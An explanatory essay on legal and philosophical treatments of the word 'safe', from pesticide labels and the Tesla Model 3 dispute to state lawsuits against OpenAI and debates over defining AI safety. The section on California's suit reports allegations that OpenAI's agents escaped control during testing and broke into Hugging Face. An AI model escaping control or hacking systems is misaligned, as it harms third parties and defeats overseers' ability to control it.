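American pesticide makers may not call their products safe on the label. The federal labeling rule, section 156.10 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations, treats terms such as "safe", "harmless" and "nonpoisonous" as false or misleading, even with a condition such as "when used as directed". It also bars safety claims that are comparative or lack numbers, such as "among the least toxic chemicals known".

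The ban also applies to advertising. In *Pesticide Labeling Questions & Answers*, the Environmental Protection Agency considers an advertisement for a pest-control service that ends with the word "Safe." It says that claims made in selling a pesticide may not differ substantially from those in the pesticide's registration, where the agency generally doesn't allow the word.

The rule doesn't include its reasons, but they are fairly clear. A pesticide is meant to kill something, and the agency registers one after weighing its risks against its benefits. Registration therefore doesn't mean that the product is harmless, but a buyer who reads "safe" on the label may think it is. The EPA has a similar concern about labels that advertise the absence of an ingredient such as the insect repellent DEET, because buyers may infer that the product is safer than one containing DEET, which may be false.

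The rule also forbids "safe when used as directed", which is odder, since that phrase at least states a condition. Perhaps the drafters expected buyers to remember the word "safe" and skip the directions.

Pesticide makers must use signal words with fixed meanings in place of the forbidden word. The scale for swallowing a product is based on the dose that kills half of the test animals. "Danger" means that this dose is 50 milligrams or less per kilogram of body weight, "Warning" means up to 500, and "Caution" means up to 5,000. The agency has similar scales for inhalation and contact with skin or eyes, and the worst result determines the word on the label. An evaluator can check that word against the toxicity data.

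The EPA's ban on calling pesticides "safe" on their labels would be hard to copy for AI. The agency reviews each label before sale and has an agreed scale to offer instead of "safe". Chatbots have no such scale, and benchmarks of the same kind of safety often disagree. A ban would stop a hospital's supplier from advertising a "safe" chatbot, but the supplier could switch to "responsible" or "aligned". The EPA's reviewers look for such substitutes, and their list of safety claims includes "trusted". If the ban also covered comparisons, the supplier couldn't tell a hospital that version 5 makes half as many dosing errors as version 4, even if careful trials had shown it.

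### Demanding proof

The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, lets companies call products safe but requires them to have a reasonable basis *before* they make the claim. Its policy statement of 1984 distinguishes two cases. If an advertisement mentions a level of support, as in "independent tests prove", the company must have at least that much. If it doesn't, the commission considers:

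- what kind of product and claim are involved;
- what would happen if the claim were false;
- how much consumers would benefit if it were true;
- what it would cost to find out;
- how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable.

A false claim about safety can injure people, so the commission normally expects competent and reliable scientific evidence for one.

Of the four techniques, this one probably suits AI best, because it works without a fixed definition of "safe". An evaluator can ask what evidence the company had on the day it made the claim. A supplier that advertised its chatbot as safe in March but did not test it until June had no basis for the claim when it made it, even if the June results were excellent.

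The commission still has to decide what an advertisement means to a reasonable consumer, but a parent and a programmer may read "safe" differently. The last item in the list is also a problem, since experts don't yet agree on how much testing is enough for a chatbot that millions of people use in unpredictable ways. The rule covers what companies tell customers, so a chief executive's forecast about human extinction would normally fall outside it.

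The rules for prescription drugs are stricter about comparisons. Under section 202.1 of title 21 of the federal regulations, an advertisement may not suggest that one drug is safer than another "in some particular" unless substantial evidence or substantial clinical experience has demonstrated that specific advantage. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled studies. Suppose drug A causes fewer strokes than drug B but more liver damage. A good trial could support the claim that A causes fewer strokes, but "safer than B" on its own would suggest far more than the trial showed.

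The same rule would improve most comparisons between AI models. A company that called its chatbot safer than a rival's would have to name the harm and give both chatbots the same test. Index totals and averages over many benchmarks would rarely meet that standard. The rule wouldn't cover harms the company left out of the comparison, so an evaluator would still have to look for them.

### Why a crash rating could not show the safest car

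The US road safety agency, NHTSA, objected to an inference of this kind in October 2018. Claims Journal's *NHTSA Warns Carmakers on ‘Safest’ Label After Tesla Boast* (2018) reports that Tesla said in a blog post that it had engineered the Model 3 to "be the safest car ever built", and that tests showed it had the lowest probability of injury of any car the agency had ever tested. The agency replied that five stars is its highest rating and that it doesn't rank cars with the same rating.

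NHTSA's chief counsel sent Tesla a cease-and-desist letter. According to CBS News, the letter said that neither the frontal crash results nor the overall scores could show that the Model 3 was safer than other five-star vehicles. The Drive's *NHTSA Wants Tesla to Stop Telling Customers ‘Misleading’ Safety Information* reports that the agency objected to comparisons between vehicles of different weights. NHTSA's guidelines allow comparisons of frontal ratings only between vehicles within 250 pounds of each other.

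The reason is in the physics of the test, in which a car hits a fixed barrier at 35 miles per hour. This resembles a head-on crash with a vehicle of the same weight going equally fast, because both stop dead. If two vehicles of masses *m₁* and *m₂* each travel at speed *v*, collide head-on and stay together, the change in the first one's speed is

Δv₁ = 2v × m₂ / (m₁ + m₂)

When a 3,600-pound car hits a 4,800-pound car head-on, each traveling at 35 miles per hour, the lighter car's speed changes by 70 × 4,800 / 8,400 = 40 miles per hour and the heavier car's by 30. Since energy rises with the square of speed, the crash is about 1.8 times as severe per pound of vehicle for the people in the lighter car. In the barrier test, both cars would change speed by 35, so their ratings can't reflect this difference. If the cars differ by only 250 pounds, the changes are about 36 and 34, close enough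 to the test to compare their ratings fairly.

Leftlane News' *Docs reveal NHTSA's criticism of Tesla Model 3 safety claims* summarises Tesla's reply. Tesla said NHTSA's own data gave the Model 3 the lowest probability of injury among nearly 1,000 vehicles. It also said the car's weight was within 250 pounds of the average vehicle's, and that the agency had never factored weight into the overall score.

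Tesla may have been right about the scores, and the last point is a fair criticism of an agency that publishes an overall score without adjusting it for weight. But the Model 3's closeness to the average weight doesn't justify a claim about *all* cars, since many were much heavier. The data supported "lowest calculated score in these tests", while a buyer would want to know about injuries on real roads.

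The agency referred the matter to the Federal Trade Commission. Green Car Reports notes that the agency had also complained in 2013, when Tesla advertised 5.4 stars on a five-star scale. When the letter became public, the year after it was sent, CBS News found the claim about the lowest probability of injury still on Tesla's website.

### Leaving vague praise alone

Under the doctrine of puffery, courts don't hold a company liable for praise so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it. "Safety is our priority" usually counts as puffery because nobody can prove it false. Even a bad accident record doesn't prove that the company ranked something else above safety.

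More specific statements can lead to liability. In 2005 a federal appeals court considered what Bridgestone and its subsidiary Firestone had said about tyres that were failing on the road. It dismissed investors' complaints about general praise of the tyres' quality, but let them sue over a statement that "objective data" reinforced the company's belief in the tyres' safety. By citing data, the company told investors that evidence existed and supported its belief, and a court can check both claims.

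In 2015 a federal court in California let taxi companies sue Uber over phrases such as "safest ride on the road". A superlative is often puffery, but Uber had explicitly compared itself with taxis and described how it screened drivers. The judge thought a reasonable customer could take the phrase to mean that an Uber ride was measurably safer.

An evaluator can borrow the courts' test by asking what fact would make a statement false. If no fact would, the statement should get no weight, whoever makes it. Perversely, under the courts' test, a company that gives no details runs less legal risk than one that publishes a failure rate. Puffery can also mislead people. A parent who reads "safety is our priority" on every page of a chatbot's website may well trust the chatbot more, even though a court would say that no reasonable person relies on the phrase.

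### What a securities filing adds

When a company sells shares to the public, investors can sue over a material misstatement in the document that registers the shares, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. They can also sue if the company left out a fact and the omission made its statements misleading.

Adding "we believe" to a safety claim doesn't remove the risk of liability. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that an opinion in a registration statement can mislead investors if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion. A company that wrote "we believe our models are safe" without disclosing that its own testers had warned against release could be liable, even if its executives sincerely disagreed with the testers.

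After a 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in 2018, Boeing announced that the model was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), an internal review had already found that part of the flight-control software posed a safety issue, and Boeing had begun to redesign it. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC could compare the statement with what Boeing knew, so it didn't need to decide how safe an aeroplane must be.

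Filings also contain a list of risks, written by lawyers who try to leave nothing out. An evaluator can compare this list with the company's advertising to see which dangers appear in only one. In a case about a privacy flaw at Google, a federal appeals court held in 2021 that describing a risk as hypothetical can mislead if it has already come true. But securities law protects investors, so a company may never have to mention that its chatbot treats some patients worse than others if this doesn't affect the share price.

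### The suits against OpenAI

American states began to test these doctrines on an AI company in June 2026, when Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive. Los Angeles Times' *'People are getting hurt'* (2026) describes this as the first suit by a state over AI safety risks. The complaint opens with OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT was "built with safety in mind", and The New Indian Express' *'Utter disregard for the risk to human life'* reports that the state answers "Not so."

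Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in the complaints. Savage Minds' *Defective Products* lists some of the messages the states attack, including "safe by default" and an app-store rating of ChatGPT as suitable for ages 13 and over. The states want penalties and, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, court orders against misleading safety claims. OpenAI says it has built in protections for children and will keep improving them.

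OpenAI could plausibly call "built with safety in mind" puffery, because it describes an intention. "Safe by default" is closer to a statement of fact, and the age rating is closer still. A court could ask whether the product was suitable for a 13-year-old on its standard settings, and look at what OpenAI's own tests had found. If the judges consider the overall impression the messages create, the vague ones may count too.

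California's suit of 16 November, over the Hugging Face hack, alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict controls and with constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Evidence can contradict this sort of assurance, and the state says OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replies that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

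IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims. The first, under the state's unfair competition law, covers both OpenAI's allegedly misleading statements and its conduct. The second is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or endangers a considerable number of people. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on anything OpenAI said, so the state could win it without showing what "safe" meant. No court has ruled on either claim.

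The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the penalty depends heavily on what the court counts as a violation. A defendant would owe $200,000 for eighty escapes, but $2.5 billion for a million misled customers.

The evidence that the lawsuit brings out may be more useful to evaluators than the penalties. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), expects that the exchange of evidence before a trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. METR had agreed not to investigate how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company responded, but a court can order OpenAI to hand over records on both. A settlement before trial could keep those records private.

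### Which claims each rule would reach

The rules leave different gaps when applied to the same company. The middle column below imagines an AI version of the pesticide rule.

| Statement by a large AI developer | SB 53's ban on misleading statements | A ban on "safe" and on safety comparisons | Advertising law's demand for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety is our priority" | too vague | probably allowed | usually puffery |
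| "Our chatbot is safe for teenagers" | not covered | forbidden | proof needed |
| "Half as many dosing errors as version 4" | not covered | forbidden, even if true | proof needed, from the same test of both |
| "We followed our safety framework before release" | covered | allowed | covered if it is part of selling the product |
| "Our model can't help anyone make a nerve agent" | covered | probably allowed | proof needed if it is part of selling the product |

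All three rules apply only when a company makes a claim. A developer that never mentions bias in its advertising has no claim to prove and no forbidden word to remove, even if its chatbot treats some patients badly. SB 53 does require large developers to assess and disclose risks they would prefer not to discuss, but it covers only catastrophic risks.

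## Whether to define, divide or drop the word

Legislators can define "safe" in each statute, so they don't need everybody to agree on what it means. Researchers, funders and journalists can't impose a definition that way, and some of them want to fix the word's meaning, split it into several words, or stop using it. An evaluator can test each proposal by asking whether it would help a hospital check a supplier's claim that its chatbot is safe.

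### One broad definition

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini define AI safety broadly. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition covers biased loan decisions, leaked personal data and the energy used in training, as well as bioterrorism and machines that escape human control.

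They expect many researchers to agree with this definition when asked but ignore it in practice. The Wikipedia article they quote defines the field as preventing accidents, misuse and other harmful consequences, then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks.

Their method is conceptual engineering, which treats a concept as a tool that people can redesign. A lexicographer records how people use a word, while a conceptual engineer asks what people need the concept for and which version would do that best. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a concept of AI safety to serve two purposes:

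- *Explanation:* it should show what the field's established research programmes have in common.
- *Harm reduction:* it should help to reduce the harm AI causes, by influencing which projects get money and which experts politicians listen to.

They use these purposes to judge two narrower concepts. One, the catastrophic conception, limits the field wholly or mainly to disasters from future systems. They think it explains the field badly, because much established work experiments on present models and applies to harms of any size. A language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained both, and separating them hides this common cause.

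In their view, the catastrophic conception also does badly at reducing harm. Two papers could describe similar experiments, and only the one with a passage about future systems would count as safety research. A developer could also talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

The engineering conception of safety covers only work that uses the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating how likely they are. It would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license very large models, although both aim to prevent harm.

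Harding and Kirk-Giannini then argue more generally that if funders choose projects only by how much harm they expect each to prevent, any narrower rule will exclude some good candidates before the comparison starts. Work on catastrophes would lose its automatic priority, but it would still be chosen whenever it was the best way to reduce harm.

That would be right if funders could estimate the harm each project prevents, but they have no reliable common scale for comparing a project that makes loans fairer with one that might slightly lower the chance of extinction. Reserving a share of the budget for each kind of harm could work better than a single ranking based on guesses. The argument also assumes, plausibly, that a wider concept of safety would change what people fund, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't measure this.

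The obvious objection to such a wide term is that it means very little. Its proponents reply that it excludes much ethical work on AI, including research on who may legitimately hold power, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on new forms of political representation. The reply is fair, although the boundary depends on the researcher's aim. Explaining a bank's loan decisions counts as AI safety if the aim is to reduce future errors, but not if the only reason is that applicants deserve an explanation.

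This reliance on aims is the main problem for the hospital. A supplier's staff can aim to reduce dosing errors and fail, so the hospital learns almost nothing about the chatbot from knowing that they do AI safety research.

### One engineering definition

Habli defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. This definition describes a state of affairs rather than a field of research, so it differs from the engineering conception that Harding and Kirk-Giannini reject. Habli wants AI safety to be "both expansive and specific". He counts discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions as harms, but wants to keep the specialist methods that other industries use to control physical and psychological harm.

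His definition is more useful to the hospital because it prompts questions about which harms, in what use, and who finds the remaining risk acceptable. It doesn't supply the answers, which will vary. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* argues that thresholds for acceptable risk should reflect the types and severity of harm in each sector, so a hospital and a games company could adopt the same definition and set very different limits.

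The definition also leaves out some things that many people would call AI safety:

- *Malicious harm.* Habli treats this as a security matter. If a novice made a pathogen with a chatbot's help, it would not count as a safety failure.
- *Harm before use.* By "use" Habli means an algorithm in its intended technological, physical and social setting. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, which is hardly an intended setting. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's wording covers development, so it clearly includes this case.
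- *Systems without a stated purpose.* Habli observes that developers of general-purpose AI often avoid specifying one, and that the organisations deploying it often can't inspect the model or its training data. They then have little basis for estimating the risk.

Habli's definition of safety would include an extinction that someone caused accidentally by using AI, so his complaint about an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats" is about priorities rather than the meaning of the word.

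Even people who want a single engineering definition disagree about what it should include. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that alignment should not count as a subset of safety, because AI developers borrow methods that engineers designed on the assumption that meeting a requirement is different from being safe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, by contrast, includes alignment research.

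### Separate names

In March 2024 a committee that advises the White House held a panel on what AI safety should include. Albergotti (2024) reported the arguments around it in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned for years that AI could cause human extinction, wanted one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for making banks' AI lend fairly, because he thought it wiser to think about different problems differently. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, advised people to name their actual concern, such as "deepfakes".

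A person at the meeting warned that if "AI safety" covered content moderation as well as biological weapons, conservatives might come to see all of it as "woke AI". The warning proved partly right, since the US government removed "safety" from its institute's name the following year.

Alondra Nelson disagreed about the history, telling Albergotti that academic researchers and technology companies' trust and safety teams had always understood safety broadly and that others were now trying to narrow it. Albergotti's account is that for most of the previous decade a small group of people who worried about catastrophe used the phrase "AI safety", while people who studied bias considered theirs a separate field. Both accounts could be true, because Nelson was describing work on safe algorithms and Albergotti was describing a phrase. Researchers could check the phrase's history by counting dated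 uses, but coming first wouldn't make either meaning better.

Some researchers already use a separate term. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses "existential safety" and explains how it relates to ordinary safety. It held that the AI then in use posed no existential risk, but that solving its safety problems could help with later, more powerful systems if the solutions still worked on them. Solutions that stopped working could create a false sense of security. Current problems that nobody classes as safety problems could also become relevant to existential safety later.

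*AI Safety vs. AI Security* reserves "safety" for unintended harm. It suggests that the term "AI safety" became prominent and broad in international reports partly because extinction is so serious.

Separate names make claims easier to evaluate. The AI Safety Index grades existential safety on its own, so readers can see the low grades that the overall totals hide. A hospital would get more useful answers by asking for "accurate dosing" and "secure records" than by asking for a "safe" chatbot, but it would still have to set the standard and the period for each.

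### What separate names might cost

Critics of separate names reply that a common name holds a coalition together. People who study bias and people who study extinction can support the same institute or bill under the heading of safety. With separate names, whoever controls the budget can keep one group's work and drop the other's. Something like this happened when Britain renamed its institute and dropped bias from its remit. Yudkowsky, by contrast, suspects that people who work on bias are broadening every term for preventing extinction in order to end work on prevention.

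"AI safety" and "AI ethics" already name two research communities, and two studies have measured how separate they are. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched the proceedings of twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025. They found 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, using keyword lists and a language model as a filter. They then labelled each author by the keywords in that author's papers, and left out anyone with only one paper.

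By Roytburg and Miller's measure, 83.1% of collaborations were between authors in the same category, far more than when they shuffled the labels at random. 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the links between the two communities. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors, the share of collaborations within a category rose to 90.7%.

People's interests are less sharply divided than their collaborations. In the same data, 51% of the authors had matched keywords from both fields. The study also does not show that the names caused the gap. People who trained in different departments and worry about different harms might have chosen different colleagues whatever they called their work.

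*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score 3,536 papers on how much each engaged with the other field and how much it combined the two fields' ideas. The model classed 95.4% as "disengaged". Only 59 papers tried to connect the fields while addressing their disagreements, and 32 mainly attacked the other field.

The 95.4% figure is less bad than it sounds. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions, but they give the lowest mark for engagement to any paper that never mentions the other field. A paper on fair lending may leave out extinction simply because it is about lending. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that both fields share concerns such as transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They recommend joint work on shared problems, which researchers could do without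 merging their fields or agreeing on a name.

### Dropping the word

The computer scientist Andrew Ng would rather talk about "responsible AI" than "AI safety". He argues in *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* that "responsible AI" emphasises the responsibility of those who build and use AI applications.

But Ng relies on the old term to explain the new one, saying that people have a responsibility not to build applications that are "unsafe or harmful". The hospital would still have to find out what makes a chatbot unsafe. His proposal also has a political aim. He believes the Bletchley summit slowed European AI development without making anyone safer, and hopes that changing the vocabulary will speed up AI's benefits.

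"Responsible AI" is no less contested than "AI safety". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh use it to cover both safety and ethics, and report that tensions between those two fields increasingly shape how governments and firms define it. For a buyer, "responsible" also has the drawback that it describes the company's conduct, not the chatbot's results. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* lists more than a dozen labels for desirable kinds of AI, including other candidates such as "trustworthy", "aligned" and "human-centered".

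The philosopher Herman Cappelen makes a more general case for giving up words in *The Concept of Democracy* (2023). He recalls that when a lawyer pressed Oscar Wilde to say whether a story was blasphemous, Wilde called it horrible and added that "blasphemous" was not a word of his. Cappelen thinks people should consider abandoning a word if it fails to pick out what they want to talk about, if it causes many verbal disputes, if using it does harm, or if better words are available. The case is strongest when all four conditions hold.

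Cappelen's own target is "democracy", but his four arguments can also be applied to "safe". They work better against a claim about a product than against the name of a field:

| Reason to drop the word | "This chatbot is safe" | "AI safety" as the name of a field |
|---|---|---|
| It misses what people want to talk about | Partly: buyers may hear "no risk" when engineers mean "tolerable risk" | Weak: people who use the name do want to discuss harm from AI |
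| It causes verbal disputes | Strong: a hospital and its supplier can sign the same sentence and mean different things | Fairly strong: people argue about which topics belong |
| Using it does harm | Strong: a supplier can advertise the broad sense and defend a narrow one | Mixed: the name attracts political attacks but also holds allies together |
| Better words are available | Strong: "fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers contain a dangerous dosing error" | Weak: the substitutes are just as disputed |

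On Cappelen's view, people can abandon a word in some settings and keep it in others. Someone might talk about karmic energies only in a yoga class. Similarly, an evaluator could avoid the unqualified word "safe" in verdicts while engineers continue to write safety cases. Cappelen admits that persuading everybody to drop an entrenched word would be very difficult, but individuals and small groups can stop using it themselves. For example, a hospital could ban unqualified uses of "safe" from its contracts.

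He also considers the objection that a political word can work like a football shirt, by helping allies recognise one another. He answers that people need shared thoughts and plans to coordinate, which a shirt doesn't provide. That answer is a bit too simple for AI safety, where a summit's title may bring people together before they have a plan, and they can work one out when they meet.

Other philosophers oppose abandoning even the word "democracy". Pinder (2025), in *Keep using “democracy” in political theory*, disputes the case for dropping it from academic work. Kazankov argues that a mismatch between what a word refers to and what its users want to talk about justifies abandoning the word only under relatively demanding conditions. The case for keeping "safe" is probably stronger than the case for keeping "democracy", because listeners often know which danger a speaker has in mind.

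### Naming a field and judging a product

These proposals conflict less than they seem to, because people need definitions for different purposes. The Institute for Law & AI distinguishes three reasons for defining AI: to build it, to study its effects on society, and to regulate it. The institute advises asking what a definition is for instead of looking for one that is best for every purpose.

The same advice applies to safety. A definition of the field helps conferences decide whom to invite and funders decide which projects to consider. It can be wide, since the organisers can still turn down a weak paper. A product claim has to be narrow enough that a test could show it to be false. If conference organisers required every paper to specify a product, a use and a failure rate, they would reject most work on machines that don't exist yet. The hospital would have no protection against dosing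 errors if it accepted any chatbot whose maker did safety research. So an evaluator can accept Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition for the conference and insist on a completed claim for the contract.

Fixing a definition too early also causes problems, especially if it contains a number. The Institute for Law & AI cites American export controls in the 1990s, which defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so quickly that officials had to change the threshold six times within a decade. A hospital can avoid some of this trouble by putting its dosing threshold in a contract that it renews each year.

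### Do shared definitions reduce disagreement?

To test directly whether defining "safety" affects disputes, researchers would have to compare a group's disputes before and after it adopted a definition. Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did so. The indirect evidence from other cases is mixed.

Safety engineers have shared a definition of safety for decades but still disagree about which risks are tolerable. Precise definitions of fairness didn't end the COMPAS dispute, but they let people see what it was about. Britain's broad 2023 definition of safety didn't stop ministers from removing bias from the institute's work.

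A definition is more likely to help if it tells people how to classify particular cases. The hospital could check this with a small test. Two pharmacists would separately mark the same 200 chatbot answers as safe or unsafe, with no guidance. They would then mark a new set of 200 using a written definition of a dangerous dosing error. If they disagreed on 30 answers in the first set and 6 in the second, the definition probably helped. The hospital could then review those 6 to see whether the wording needed more work or the pharmacists disagreed about acceptable risk.
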